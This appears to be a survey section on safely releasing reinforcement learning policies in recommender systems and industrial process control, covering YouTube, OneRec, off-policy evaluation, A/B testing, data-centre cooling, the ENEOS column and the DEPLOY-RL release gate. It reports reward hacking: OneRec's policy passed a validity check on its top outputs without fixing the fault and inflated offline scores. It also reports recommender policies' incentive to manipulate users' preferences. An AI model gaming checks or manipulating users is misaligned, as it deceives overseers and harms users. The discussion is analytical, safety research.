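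A policy trained to maximize long-term reward has an incentive to make users easier to satisfy. For example, a listener who has come to want only one genre is easier to please than one with varied tastes. Records of behaviour may not show whether the policy has changed its users. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) explains that a policy that gets better at predicting its users may have either learned their preferences or changed them.

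In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) trained a model on records of past interactions to estimate how users' preferences would change under an unreleased recommender. They then defined "safe shifts", a range of acceptable change that can be based on how preferences would change without the recommender's interference. An operator can use this range to compare policies or to penalize a policy during training.

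In simulated experiments, the model was effective at estimating users' preferences and their responses to new recommenders. Researchers could check the estimates because they knew the simulated users' true preferences. On a real platform, nobody can observe users' preferences directly. It is also hard to find out how tastes would have developed without recommendations, because nearly every user receives them.

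### YouTube's 2019 recommender

Rawat considers YouTube's system the clearest public case of a formal reinforcement learning result used in an already sophisticated product. The policy chose from about a million videos using REINFORCE, an algorithm that makes an action more likely in proportion to the return that followed it. The policy was one of several systems that nominated videos, and a separate model ranked the combined list.

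The policy learned from choices made by other recommenders, so it could reproduce their biases. YouTube's researchers showed this in a simulation with ten videos, where video i earned a reward of i and the old recommender showed it with probability (11 − i)/55. Without correction, the new policy learned to show each video in proportion to its reward multiplied by that probability. It therefore showed video 10, the best one, 4.5 percent of the time, and videos 5 and 6 13.6 percent of the time each. When the researchers weighted each record by the new policy's probability of showing the video divided by the old recommender's, the policy learned to pick the best video.

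YouTube also needed a list of good videos, not just one. If the system draws K videos independently from the policy, a video with probability π appears at least once with probability 1 − (1 − π)ᴷ. Optimizing that chance multiplies each update by

λ = K(1 − π)ᴷ⁻¹

With K = 16, which YouTube used, a video at π = 0.001 has a multiplier of 15.8. At π = 0.1 the multiplier is 3.3, because the video already has an 81 percent chance of appearing. At π = 0.5 it is about 0.0005, so the policy stops putting more probability on a video that is almost certain to appear.

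In live tests, this change raised watch time by 0.85 percent and reduced the number of videos viewed by 0.16 percent. Earlier, the reweighting had nearly tripled nominations of videos from outside the historically top ranks, with no significant change in watch time. YouTube capped the weights at e³, or about 20, to keep training stable. Raising the cap to e⁵, or about 148, reduced watch time by 0.52 percent.

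These results support the corrections, but they don't show that planning for users' long-term satisfaction produced the gains. Rawat notes that the researchers never isolated the effect of this planning and reported no explicit guardrails for safety, quality or diversity.

Rawat finds that companies in the field deployments he surveys confine learning to one component and keep existing controls around it. On the shopping site Taobao, for example, engineers combined a learned score for new products with the ordinary ranking score and limited the learned score's weight. Page views of new products rose by 8.67 percent in a one-week live test. Confining learning in this way limits what a bad update can do, but makes it harder to evaluate the policy by itself.

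### OneRec and its stability measures

OneRec replaces the usual series of retrieval and ranking models with a single network that generates a video's identifier as a short sequence of codes. Three codes with 8,192 possible values each allow about 550 billion sequences, far more than the number of videos, so most sequences do not correspond to any video.

Training uses a variant of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each sampled user, the policy generates a group of videos and the reward model scores them. A video's advantage is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Each update makes videos with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely. The size of the change for each video also depends on the ratio of its current probability to its probability when the group was generated.

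GRPO limits the ratio of a video's new probability to its old one for good videos but can leave it unlimited for bad ones. If a bad video's probability has risen from 0.001 to 0.01, the ratio is 10 and the update is ten times as strong as usual. A few such videos can destabilize training. OneRec limits the ratio to 1 + ε + δ, where ε is GRPO's ordinary limit on change and δ is 0.1. If ε were 0.2, a ratio of 10 would be reduced to 1.3.

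*Exploration of Reinforcement Learning in Generative Recommendation Models* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) identifies two further weaknesses in methods like GRPO. Clipping makes some samples contribute nothing to learning, and updates may stay large even when the policy is already confident about a video. The proposed alternative bounds every update and shrinks it as the policy becomes confident. On public datasets, training was more stable than with competing methods, and recommendations were about as accurate or better. Bounding an update doesn't guarantee that it improves the policy.

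Reinforcement learning also damaged OneRec's ability to produce valid identifiers. Training that made bad videos less probable also reduced the probabilities of many valid identifiers to the level of invalid ones, and the share of valid outputs dropped below 50 percent. The engineers added a reward for valid identifiers, checking 5 of every 128 outputs. When they checked the five most probable, the policy learned to pass the check without fixing the fault. Those five soon became 100 percent valid, but validity across all 128 rose and then fell. When they checked five at random, overall validity reached 95 percent and did not decline.

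Kuaishou tested OneRec for a week on 5 percent of traffic in its main app and in Kuaishou Lite. One version used the policy alone, and the other used the reward model to select from the videos the policy generated.

| Change compared with the old system | Policy alone | With reward-model selection |
|---|---|---|
| Time in app, Kuaishou | +0.01% | +0.54% |
| Time in app, Kuaishou Lite | +0.06% | +1.24% |
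| Likes, Kuaishou | −2.00% | +2.43% |
| Follows, Kuaishou | −2.88% | +3.24% |
| Comments, Kuaishou | −1.56% | +5.27% |

The *OneRec Technical Report* says the policy alone matched the old system, which is true of time in the app but not of likes, follows or comments. The gains depended on the selection step, so the release candidate has to include it.

Later systems built on OneRec went through similar tests. *Multi-Decoder OneRec* (2026) reports a seven-day test at Kwai Brazil in which 7.32 percent of devices got the new version. Usage time rose 0.37 percent, and the share of users who returned after seven days also rose. This version supplied candidates to separate ranking stages, so it was closer to the arrangement Rawat describes. The *OneReason Technical Report* (2026) reports that the new system increased revenue in a ten-day test in part of Kuaishou's local-services business, with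 5 percent of traffic in each group.

### From recorded data to live users

Engineers can use off-policy evaluation before any user sees a new policy. Facebook's system logged the probability of each decision and automatically ran six estimators to choose which policies to test live. Sakhi, Gilotte and Rohde (2026) conclude in *Exploiting Similarities in A/B Testing with Off-Policy Estimation* that such estimates cannot generally replace live tests, because they become unreliable when the policies differ substantially.

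Rawat shows how badly this can fail in a simulated shop where the true value of every policy is known. The seller chooses a discount for each customer, and frequent discounts make later customers expect them. Of six candidate policies, the best offered no discounts and was worth 3.95, while the worst was worth 3.61. The table shows how well the direct method ranked the candidates from three kinds of records.

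| Source of the records | Best policy's time in conditions the records barely covered | Correlation with the true ranking | Value lost by the policy selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random discounts | 75% | −0.04 | 0.21 |
| One existing policy, with some random choices | 90% | −0.33 | 0.25 |
| A mixture of seven past policies | 0% | 0.70 | 0.04 |

Picking a candidate at random would lose about 0.20 on average, so the records with random discounts were no help. These records included every discount, but the discounts averaged out to a moderate level over time, so almost no customers in the records had stopped expecting discounts, as they would under the best policy. For a recommender, this suggests that records from several earlier policies are more useful than a large number from one policy, even if that policy sometimes acts at random.

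Engineers can also test a policy on simulated users. Matveev and colleagues trained a model to predict whether a listener would like a track and how much of it they would play. They used the model to help evaluate a REINFORCE policy, trained to maximize reward over a whole listening session, and compared that policy with two conventional ones. The existing recommender's average reward per session in the test data was 0.5855.

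| Method of estimation | Predicts the next track | Trained on liked or finished tracks | REINFORCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance weighting | 1.3065 | 1.3317 | 1.4677 |
| Direct method, with simulated users | 0.5279 | 0.5384 | 0.5395 |
| Doubly robust | 0.6046 | 0.6184 | 0.6306 |

All three methods rank REINFORCE first, but they differ on whether it beats the existing recommender. Importance weighting puts it at two and a half times the existing recommender's level, the doubly robust estimate puts it 8 percent above that level, and the direct method puts it 8 percent below. Matveev and colleagues state that all their results are offline and cannot fully replace a live test.

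They also let each policy simulate several possible sessions and choose the track that led to the best one. Estimated rewards rose, but the researchers used the same simulated users to choose the tracks and to evaluate the results, so they do not treat the increase as independent evidence of better recommendations.

The next step can be shadow running, in which the new policy processes real requests but users still see the old policy's choices. This can reveal crashes, invalid outputs and slow responses. These problems matter at Kuaishou because its system handles over 400,000 requests a second and must answer each within half a second. Shadow running can also show which creators would gain or lose exposure, but not how users would react to the new recommendations, because users never see them.

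For that, companies run an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to the old or new policy and compares the results. The number of users needed in each group to detect a difference δ is roughly

n = 15.7 × (σ/δ)²

where σ is the standard deviation between users. This gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. If σ is as large as the average, detecting a 0.1 percent change takes 15.7 million users per group. Kuaishou's feeds have 400 million daily users, so a 5 percent group contains about 20 million. A smaller company would have to run a longer test or accept that it will miss small losses.

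Jeunen (2026), in *Accelerating A/B-Tests with Counterfactual Estimation*, points out that when both policies would make the same choice, the user's response adds noise but gives no information about the difference between them. Jeunen, like Sakhi and colleagues, uses the policies' action probabilities to remove some of this noise. Their methods help most with small updates, which companies make most often.

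Guardrail metrics are measures that must not fall by more than an agreed amount, even if the main metric improves. As a related safeguard, Facebook used an automatic controller that adjusted its notification policy's threshold so that the policy sent about as many notifications as the old system. If a test goes well, the operator can widen the release in stages. After one-week tests of OneRec, Kuaishou expanded it to about 25 percent of requests in its main feeds and all requests in its local-services business.

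If a new policy causes problems, the operator can roll back to the previous one. However, users' histories will still include what the new policy showed them, and the old policy will take those histories as input. An operator who retrains on recent data also has to decide whether to exclude the period of the bad release.

### How offline wins relate to launches

*AutoLR* (Zhang, Chen and Xiao, 2026) gives a rare account of how many experiments were needed to produce a few launches. The system it describes uses language models to propose, write and test changes to the recommender in DASHEN, a gaming-community app owned by the Chinese company NetEase. The changes were not limited to reinforcement learning, but any new policy would face the same launch decisions. Engineers choose which candidates get an A/B test, and human reviewers decide on full release.

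An audit at one company found 1,586 completed offline evaluations and nine launch reviews with positive live results. The company had not kept records linking offline candidates to live tests, so the ratio of these counts is not a success rate for offline experiments. The audit also cannot show how often an offline win led to a launch, or how many offline winners failed with real users.

AutoLR accepted a change as the new baseline if it raised the offline score by enough and did not lower any protected metric too far. The audit used a gain of 0.001 as a reference threshold, and 4.7 percent of candidates in one of the two feeds exceeded it. The developers had not measured how much scores varied when they repeated the same experiment. If that variation had a standard deviation of 0.0006, changes with no effect would exceed the threshold 4.8 percent of the time, so chance alone could produce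 a similar number of apparent improvements.

Zhang and colleagues call the resulting danger a "KEEP ratchet". Once AutoLR accepts a lucky result, it builds later changes on it, so the record of steady improvement may not reflect real progress. Zhang and colleagues recommend repeating an experiment before changing the baseline. The human review protects users from many of these mistakes, but engineers may still waste months building on a change that had no effect.

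When OneRec's policy learned from its own latest recommendations instead of those of an earlier model, its offline score, the predicted chance of viewing, rose 5.61 percent, but time in the app rose only 0.04 percent in live use. Kuaishou's engineers attributed the gap to slight reward hacking, meaning that the policy had learned to exploit flaws in the reward.

### What A/B tests miss

The tests of OneRec and its successors lasted between seven and ten days. A feed of sensational clips might raise watch time in the first week and drive people away after six months, but a one-week test would show only the gain. Operators can keep a small group of users on the old policy for much longer. If they never retrain that policy, it will become outdated, and part of the difference between the two groups will be due to its age.

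A/B tests also usually rely on the assumption that one user's treatment does not affect another's results. Sakhi and colleagues make this assumption explicitly and note that other researchers are developing methods for cases where it fails. The assumption can fail in a recommender because both groups of users draw on the same videos and creators. If the new policy makes a video popular in the test group, the old policy may also recommend it more because its popularity has risen, which makes the two policies look more alike than they are.

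Effects on creators are especially easy to miss. If a new policy would cut a creator's audience by 40 percent, a test on 5 percent of users cuts it by only 2 percent. The creator probably won't notice a drop that small or post less because of it. After full release, the creator's audience falls by 40 percent and they may stop posting, which affects every user who liked their videos.

An average over all users can hide harm to a small group. If 1 percent of users are recovering from an eating disorder, a test group of 20 million contains 200,000 of them. Under the same assumptions as before, the test could reliably detect a change of about 0.9 percent in this group, compared with 0.1 percent for all users. Detecting harm even at that level requires the operator to know who belongs to the group and to measure something relevant to them, since more time spent watching diet videos would count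 as an improvement in watch time.

### What the EU's Digital Services Act requires

The Digital Services Act places its strictest duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must assess systemic risks every year and before introducing functions likely to have a critical impact on those risks. These include risks to fundamental rights, elections, children and mental health. Each assessment must consider the design of their recommender systems.

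The companies must then reduce the risks they find, and the Act lists testing and adapting recommender systems among the possible measures. They must also offer at least one version of each recommender that does not rely on profiling, and pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The European Commission can fine them up to 6 percent of their worldwide annual turnover.

In January 2026, the Commission extended an investigation of X to cover the risks of its recommender systems, including its switch to a recommender based on the AI model Grok. In February, the Commission reached a preliminary finding that TikTok's addictive design broke the law, citing its highly personalized recommender and features such as infinite scroll and autoplay. The Commission's €120 million fine against X in December 2025 concerned other duties, such as advertising transparency and researchers' access to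 data.

None of these duties directly addresses policy stability. The Act does not limit how much recommendations may change between versions or require operators to test for regressions or keep an earlier policy ready for rollback. A company could treat a sudden loss of exposure for certain creators as a systemic risk, for example to freedom of expression, but only if it notices the loss.

The requirement to assess major changes in advance suits a switch like X's better than it suits daily retraining. A policy retrained every day goes through about 365 versions between annual audits, and each version may seem too minor for its own assessment. An auditor can still examine how the company trains, tests and releases its policies.

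## Industrial process control

A chemical plant may have only one column of a given kind, in which case it can't test a new policy on a small share of its operations, as a recommender can with 5 percent of its users. A bad policy can spoil product, wear out equipment or injure people. Plants already have controllers that handle most tasks well, so a learned policy has to improve on them.

### The controllers that plants already use

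The standard method is PID control, short for proportional-integral-derivative, which Yokogawa (2022), a Japanese maker of control systems, traces to a proposal by Nicolas Minorsky in 1922. For the hot-water tank, a PID controller would set

power = 50 + K_P·e + K_I·(sum of past errors) + K_D·(latest change in the error)

where the error e is 60 °C minus the measured temperature, and engineers choose the three gains K. With K_P = 10 and the other gains at 0, the heater runs at 80 percent when the water is at 57 °C. Suppose limescale means that the heater needs 60 percent power to hold the water steady. This controller then settles at 59 °C, because only an error of 1 degree produces the extra 10 points of power. The integral term removes the offset, since past errors keep adding up until the water reaches 60 °C. The derivative term responds to how fast the error is changing, which can reduce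 overshoot.

A badly tuned PID controller can oscillate too. With a clean heater and K_P = 100, an error of 0.4 degrees becomes −0.4 a minute later, then 0.4 again, indefinitely. An engineer can stop the oscillation by lowering K_P, but a neural network has no equivalent setting.

Rawat defines model predictive control as repeatedly solving a control problem over a limited period using an explicit model. Every minute, such a controller for a hot-water tank would predict the effects of different heating plans over the next hour, pick the best plan that keeps the water below 70 °C, and carry out the first minute of it. It can heat water before the morning showers, while a PID controller responds only after an error appears. *Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (2018) applies the method to fan speeds and water flow on server floors.

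Process plants often use a model in this way to choose targets for their PID loops, a method called advanced process control. According to Yokogawa, PID control copes poorly with several disturbances at once and with frequent target changes. Advanced process control has trouble with rapid vaporization, large changes in raw materials and changes in machinery. In these cases experienced operators take over by hand, so companies have tried using reinforcement learning instead.

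### How an unstable policy damages a plant

A policy whose actions oscillate wears out the valves it controls. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* (2026) describes a distillation column where operators adjusted two valves about every 15 minutes, or roughly 35,000 times a year. A policy that moved them every minute would make about 526,000 adjustments a year. Training the policy to act smoothly can reduce the wear but may slow its reaction to an emergency.

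Slower cycling can also do damage because it spreads through connected equipment. If the liquid level in one column rises and falls every hour, the flow to the next unit may do the same. Large machines can withstand very little cycling. In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) used a policy to control two cooling plants and required that the chillers (large refrigeration machines) turn on and off no more than once every two hours.

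Cycling can push a product out of specification even when its average quality is good. Suppose a product must be at least 99.5 percent pure, and its purity swings smoothly between 99.3 and 99.9 percent. The average is 99.6 percent, but the product is below specification about 39 percent of the time. Unless a storage tank blends the impure product with the rest, the plant has wasted the fuel, labour and time used to make it. A reward based on average purity would not reveal the problem.

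The most serious hazard is a policy that repeatedly pushes the plant to the point where its safety system has to shut it down.

### A safety system separate from the controller

IEC 61511, the functional safety standard for the process industries, requires the safety system to be separate enough from the ordinary controller that a fault in the controller cannot disable the protection. For the tank, this could mean a cut-out switch with its own thermometer and its own way of disconnecting the heater. A new policy could not then override the switch, whatever command it sent.

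IEC 61508, the general standard behind it, defines four safety integrity levels. For a safety function needed no more than once a year, each level sets a maximum probability that the function will fail when needed.

| Safety integrity level | Average chance of failure when needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 |

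Engineers choose the level according to how much risk the protection must remove, which depends on how often they expect to need it. Suppose the tank's cut-out fails 1 time in 200, and the old controller overheats the water once in ten years. The water then scalds someone about once in 2,000 years. If a new policy overheats the water once a year, someone is scalded about once in 200 years, even though the cut-out is just as reliable. If the cut-out is needed more than once a year, it no longer counts as rarely needed under IEC 61508, and different limits apply, expressed as dangerous failures per hour.

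A separate safety system limits what an unstable policy can do, but the calculation behind that system assumes a certain rate of trips (occasions when it has to intervene). An operator who installs a learned policy has to recheck that assumption and keep counting trips afterwards.

### Cooling Google's data centres

In 2016, Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind introduced a system that recommended data centre cooling settings, which operators then entered by hand. Operators found that this took too much effort and asked for automation. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the next version, which controlled the cooling directly. Every five minutes, it read thousands of sensors, used neural networks to predict how possible actions would affect energy use and temperature, and chose the action predicted to use the least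 energy from those that met its safety limits.

The system discarded actions when its confidence was low. It checked the remaining actions against the operators' limits, and the data centre's local controller then checked the chosen action against its own limits. If the system broke a limit, control passed smoothly to a neutral state. Operators could also end AI control at any time and return to the ordinary rules. Google kept the system within a narrower range of conditions than it might have used, accepting smaller savings in exchange for safety.

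Over nine months, the improvement in cooling efficiency grew from 12 percent to about 30 percent. Google measured the gains against the data centres' past performance, so changes in equipment or weather may explain part of them.

### Two commercial buildings

Luo and colleagues, working with the building-controls company Trane, tested a related system, BCOOLER, in a fairer comparison. The test sites were a university and a complex of shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. For three months at each site, BCOOLER and Trane's rule-based controller ran the cooling plant on alternate days. The researchers excluded the first two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and demand for cooling.

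BCOOLER used about 9 percent less energy than Trane's rules at one site and 13 percent less at the other. Trane's rules were a demanding baseline because engineers had tuned them before the test. The savings were smaller in warm weather and at high load, when the equipment was running close to its limits. The tests took place between the cool and hot seasons, so they are weaker evidence about the hottest weeks of summer.

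BCOOLER chose 12 settings every five minutes. Ten neural networks predicted the energy use and 24 sensor readings for up to 100,000 combinations of settings. The system rejected a combination if

μ + σ > limit

where μ is the networks' average prediction for a reading and σ is the standard deviation between them. If the limit on a water temperature is 45 °F and the average prediction is 44.2, the system accepts the combination when σ is 0.5 and rejects it when σ is 1. From the remaining combinations it usually picked the one with the lowest energy use, after adding a similar allowance for uncertainty. In 5 percent of decisions it tried a promising but uncertain combination instead, which works out at about 14 experiments a day on a working plant.

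Luo and colleagues retrained the networks every day with all the data collected so far, so BCOOLER performed policy iteration on the real equipment. Nothing guaranteed that each day's policy would be at least as good as the last. The researchers relied on limits, a fallback and their own tests of the networks.

Those tests uncovered a fault that ordinary accuracy scores had missed. Early networks predicted energy use well without using the settings they were meant to help choose. Trane's controller had almost always used the same settings, so the records contained little information about the effect of changing them. The researchers listed a few dozen relationships that engineers understood, such as the extra energy that a second chiller uses when one is enough. They altered one setting at a time and checked whether the predictions followed these relationships.

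The average result of these checks became the main factor in deciding whether to deploy a new model. Choosing the inputs more carefully improved this average even though ordinary prediction error sometimes rose, so a release rule based on prediction error alone could have kept the worse model. Training only on BCOOLER's own data also improved the average, although Trane's controller had produced about ten times as much data.

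### What the cooling policy was not allowed to do

BCOOLER had 59 limits on its actions, which the software could enforce with certainty. It also had 24 limits on sensor readings, which it could not guarantee because they depended on predictions. It broke the sensor limits about as often as Trane's controller did, partly because some were too tight for either controller to meet. When limits conflicted and left no permitted action, control returned to Trane's rules.

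Engineers wrote rules for how many chillers to run instead of leaving that decision to the learned part of the system, because switching one off has to allow for the next two hours of demand and the networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead. They left the order in which chillers took turns out of BCOOLER's control altogether, because the effects of that order last for weeks.

AI control could begin only after an operator turned a switch. It ended automatically if BCOOLER broke a limit by more than the tolerated amount or failed to produce an action, and either Trane or the researchers could end it by hand. After a manual stop, Trane had to turn the switch again before AI control could resume. The building's management system could modify any action before it reached the equipment.

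One of BCOOLER's successes suggests a hazard that these limits may not prevent. A chiller's thermometer read 2 °F higher than the main one, so setting the chiller to 45 °F produced water at 43 °F. BCOOLER learned to set it to 47 °F, which gave exactly the permitted 45 °F and saved energy. If a technician recalibrated the chiller's thermometer, the same setting would produce water at 47 °F until the policy adapted. Routine maintenance can therefore make a good policy break a limit, so the people responsible for the policy need to know when maintenance is done.

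Savings grew during the tests, but Luo and colleagues could not tell whether the increase came from better learning, software fixes or cooler weather. They also had no time to remove the safeguards one by one to find out which mattered.

### A distillation column at ENEOS Materials

The column in Control Global's account purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, at a plant in Yokkaichi, Japan. Operators had to keep its liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible in place of steam. Rain or snow could upset this balance, and attempts to automate the task with PID and advanced process control had failed.

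Yokogawa and the plant's owner (then JSR, now ENEOS Materials) used a reinforcement learning controller called FKDPP (Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming) to operate the two valves. They trained it on a simulator of the plant. Engineers then checked how it would have behaved on past data, including data from past problems, and trained it further if its actions were hard to explain.

For the next six months, the controller only made recommendations. Operators reviewed them and entered the ones they accepted by hand. This showed how the real column responded, which shadow running cannot do, but only for actions the operators approved of. The policy's more surprising moves may have reached the plant for the first time when it took direct control. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's staff recalls operators calling several times during that period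 to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of.

The first period of direct control lasted 35 days, from January 17 to February 21, 2022, with no manual takeover and no product out of specification. If the days were independent, the underlying rate of such problems was below about 8 percent of days, at 95 percent confidence. Yokogawa (2023) announced the controller's formal adoption after nearly a year of testing. The column had used 40 percent less steam than under manual control, while the outdoor temperature varied by about 40 °C.

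ENEOS says that by 2026 the controller had run for more than four years without model-related problems. Four years of trouble-free days would lower the upper limit on the share of days with problems to about 0.2 percent. All these figures come from the companies involved, and Yokogawa, which sells the controller, sponsored Control Global's coverage. The companies compared the results with earlier manual operation rather than alternating days as Luo and colleagues did.

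The four years also cover more than one policy. Yokogawa announced in 2023 that the same model could stay in use after engineers modified the plant during a maintenance shutdown. It later wrote that a new, more stable version began work in April 2022, after a scheduled shutdown. The two statements may refer to different shutdowns or different changes. Either way, the 35-day test is direct evidence only for the first version.

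Yoshiro Sakura, the ENEOS manager who presented the project, said that the model "was never the only safety barrier". Rule-based limits restricted the policy's commands, and the plant's alarms, interlocks (devices that block unsafe operations) and other safety systems stayed active. Operators could also stop the AI and return to conventional control.

ENEOS is developing a new version of the policy that aims to keep the liquid level within about 2 percent of its target, compared with 5 percent for the current version. If the new version doesn't perform well enough, staff plan to return to the current learned policy, which now serves as the baseline.

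Takamitsu Matsubara, whose research group developed FKDPP with Yokogawa, also co-wrote the work on cautious policy updates described earlier. He attributed the controller's reliability to the process control knowledge engineers had built into its reward.

| System | What the policy controlled | What it could not change | What could end its control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google data centres | Cooling settings | The operators' limits and the local controller's limits | Operators, or automatic transfer after a violation |
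| Commercial buildings | Temperatures, flows and some equipment | The order of the chillers, and 59 limits on actions | Trane, the researchers, or automatic transfer |
| ENEOS column | Two valves | Rule-based limits, alarms and interlocks | Operators |

### DEPLOY-RL's test for release

At these sites, people relied largely on their own judgement to decide when a policy was ready. *DEPLOY-RL* (Jang, Baek and colleagues, 2026) proposes a statistical rule that approves a policy, refuses it or abstains. If the rule abstains, a conventional controller runs the process. *DEPLOY-RL* tests the rule only in simulation, on a model of a paper machine and on the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard simulated chemical plant.

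The operator first writes a "deployment contract" that specifies how often stress conditions occur, such as sensor noise, delays and drifting equipment. The experiments used a mix of 70 percent normal operation and 30 percent stress. The contract also sets the highest acceptable failure rate, 5 percent of scenarios, and names the fallback controller.

Each simulated scenario then receives a score:

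score = 1 − (0.5 × violation rate + 0.3 × tail risk + 0.2 × recovery time)

Tail risk measures the worst outcomes, and recovery time is a fraction of the whole run. A score below 0.8 counts as a failure. A violation rate of 20 percent, a tail risk of 0.2 and a recovery time of 0.1 give a score of 0.82, so that scenario passes even though the policy often broke its limits. An operator using the method would have to decide whether this definition of failure is strict enough.

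Next comes a search for the boundary between conditions that the policy can handle and conditions in which it fails. A statistical model predicts the score μ for untested conditions, along with its uncertainty σ. The program runs the simulation that maximizes

priority = −|μ − 0.8| + β·σ + γ·w

The first term favours conditions near the boundary, and the second favours those about which little is known. The weight w is larger for conditions that the contract makes likely. For the tank, the search would spend little time on mild days or very rare extremes, and more on common conditions that the policy barely handles. The method needed an average of 152 simulations per policy.

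A neural network, trained on 200 other policies, turns a summary of this search into a predicted risk p̂ between 0 and 1. The network may be overconfident, so Jang and colleagues correct it by conformal calibration, a method that uses past prediction errors to set a safety margin. They trained about 500 calibration policies, using 18 combinations of training settings and 28 random seeds for each. They ran each policy in fresh scenarios drawn from the contract and labelled it unsafe (y = 1) if it failed in more than 5 percent of them, and safe (y = 0) otherwise. Each policy's error is

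s = max(0, y − p̂)

A safe policy has an error of 0, and an unsafe one with a predicted risk of 0.7 has an error of 0.3. The margin q is the error that ranks at ⌈0.9 × (n + 1)⌉ when the n errors are in ascending order. For 500 policies, that is the 451st. The decision follows from the predicted risk and the margin:

- approve if p̂ + q is at most 0.05
- refuse if p̂ is above 0.05
- otherwise abstain and use the fallback.

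Suppose 100 of the 500 policies are unsafe, and the network predicts a risk of at least 0.98 for 60 of them. The errors for those 60 and the 400 safe policies, 460 in total, are then no larger than 0.02, so q is at most 0.02. If q is exactly 0.02, the rule approves policies with a predicted risk of up to 0.03 and abstains between 0.03 and 0.05.

If q exceeds 0.05, the rule cannot approve any policy. This can happen even when the network predicts failure rates perfectly. For example, a policy that fails in 8 percent of scenarios counts as unsafe, so a prediction of exactly 0.08 has an error of 0.92. The network therefore has to give most unsafe policies a risk close to 1, so p̂ works better as the probability that a policy is unsafe than as a prediction of how often it will fail.

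### What the 10 percent guarantee means

Jang and colleagues prove that

P(approved and unsafe) ≤ 0.10

With at least 90 percent probability, a new policy's error is no larger than q. An unsafe policy is approved only if its predicted risk is at most 0.05 − q, which makes its error at least 0.95 + q. That error is larger than q, so it can occur at most 10 percent of the time.

An operator about to start up an approved policy needs a different number, the chance that this policy is unsafe given that the rule approved it:

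P(unsafe, given approval) ≤ 0.10 / P(approved)

Up to 12.5 percent of approved policies could be unsafe if the rule approves 80 percent of all policies, and up to half could be unsafe if it approves only 20 percent.

A useless predictor can also satisfy the guarantee. If only 49 of the 500 calibration policies are unsafe, the other 451 have an error of 0, so q is 0 whatever the network predicts. A network that always predicted a risk of 0 would then approve every policy. About 9.8 percent of them would be unsafe, which is still within the limit.

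Repeated attempts weaken the protection further. Suppose each newly trained policy has a 10 percent chance of being approved and safe, a 10 percent chance of being approved and unsafe, and an 80 percent chance of not being approved. Every attempt satisfies the guarantee, but an operator who keeps retraining until a policy passes will end up with an unsafe one half the time.

The proof also assumes exchangeability, meaning that the new policy is statistically like another member of the calibration group. Jang and colleagues list selection bias and changing training conditions as ways to break this assumption. An engineer who trains 50 policies and submits the one with the lowest predicted risk may be choosing the one whose risk the network has underestimated most. Similarly, if the calibration policies came from the end of ordinary training runs, but the release candidate is a checkpoint picked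 from an unstable run that oscillated, the errors measured on the calibration policies may not apply to it.

### Performance in simulation

Jang and colleagues report that 4.4 percent of the policies their rule approved were unsafe, averaged over the two simulated plants (3.7 percent for the paper machine and 5.1 percent for the chemical plant). The best competing gate in their main comparison, which used the disagreement between several neural networks, had a rate of 8.6 percent. These rates are shares of approved policies, so they bear more directly on the operator's question than the guarantee does, but they are experimental results without a proof.

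The paper also reports 88.6 percent "coverage", the share of policies that received a definite decision. Refusals count as definite decisions, so a gate that refused 80 percent of policies and approved 8.6 percent would have the same coverage.

The lead over rival methods is smaller in a second comparison, which adjusts each method to 85 percent coverage. DEPLOY-RL's rate is 4.8 percent, compared with 7.2 percent for Straddle, a gate based on an older boundary search that does not appear in the main comparison. Straddle needed 185 simulations per policy, so the claim of roughly twice the efficiency holds only against the other gates, which needed 280 or more.

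These counts exclude calibration. Jang and colleagues suggest labelling each policy with at least 500 scenarios, so 500 policies would need at least 250,000 simulations, and all the policies must be trained first. That may be practical for a company with many similar machines, but ENEOS had one column and wanted one good policy for it.

Abstaining can also be unsafe. The fallback was a cautious form of model predictive control, and that type of controller had an unsafe rate of 11.2 percent in the researchers' own tests. A plant may still prefer it because engineers understand how it fails, but they would have to test it under the same contract.

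The results also depend on how well the contract describes real conditions.

| Conditions compared with the contract | Approved policies that were unsafe |
|---|---|
| As specified | 4.4% |
| 10% different | 7.2% |
| 30% different | 19.4% |
| 30% different, with repeated recalibration | 9.2% |

Recalibration removed most of the increase, but the operator must notice that conditions have changed and have simulations or data that reflect the change. Jang and colleagues recommend checking the simulator against the plant and running the policy in shadow mode before release. They present DEPLOY-RL as an additional check, not a replacement for certification.

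### Standards for AI and functional safety

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence. Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), known as TR 5469, is an informative technical report and sets no requirements. The report notes that mature functional safety standards do not cover AI, and that some forbid it. The Bureau of Indian Standards has adopted the same text as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024).

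The report sorts uses of AI by their effect on safety. At level A the AI is part of the safety system, and at level B engineers use it only to develop that system. At level C the AI is outside the safety system but can affect it indirectly, for example by changing how often the system has to act. At level D the AI is kept separate and its behaviour is controlled, which ensures that it has no effect on the safety function.

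The ENEOS policy seems to belong at level C rather than level D. The plant's interlocks work independently of it, which suggests level D, but a policy that controls valves can change how often the interlocks have to act, and the report gives this as an example of level C. The level matters for retraining because the report allows learning during operation only at level D. A policy like BCOOLER, which changes every day, would be hard to fit into level C if it controlled a process that could trip a safety system.

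A second scale classifies the technology. Class I covers AI that engineers can develop and review under existing standards, and class II covers AI that needs additional methods. Class III covers AI for which, according to the report, no known methods would reduce the risk enough. Deep learning models will probably fall mostly into class II or III, according to the same report.

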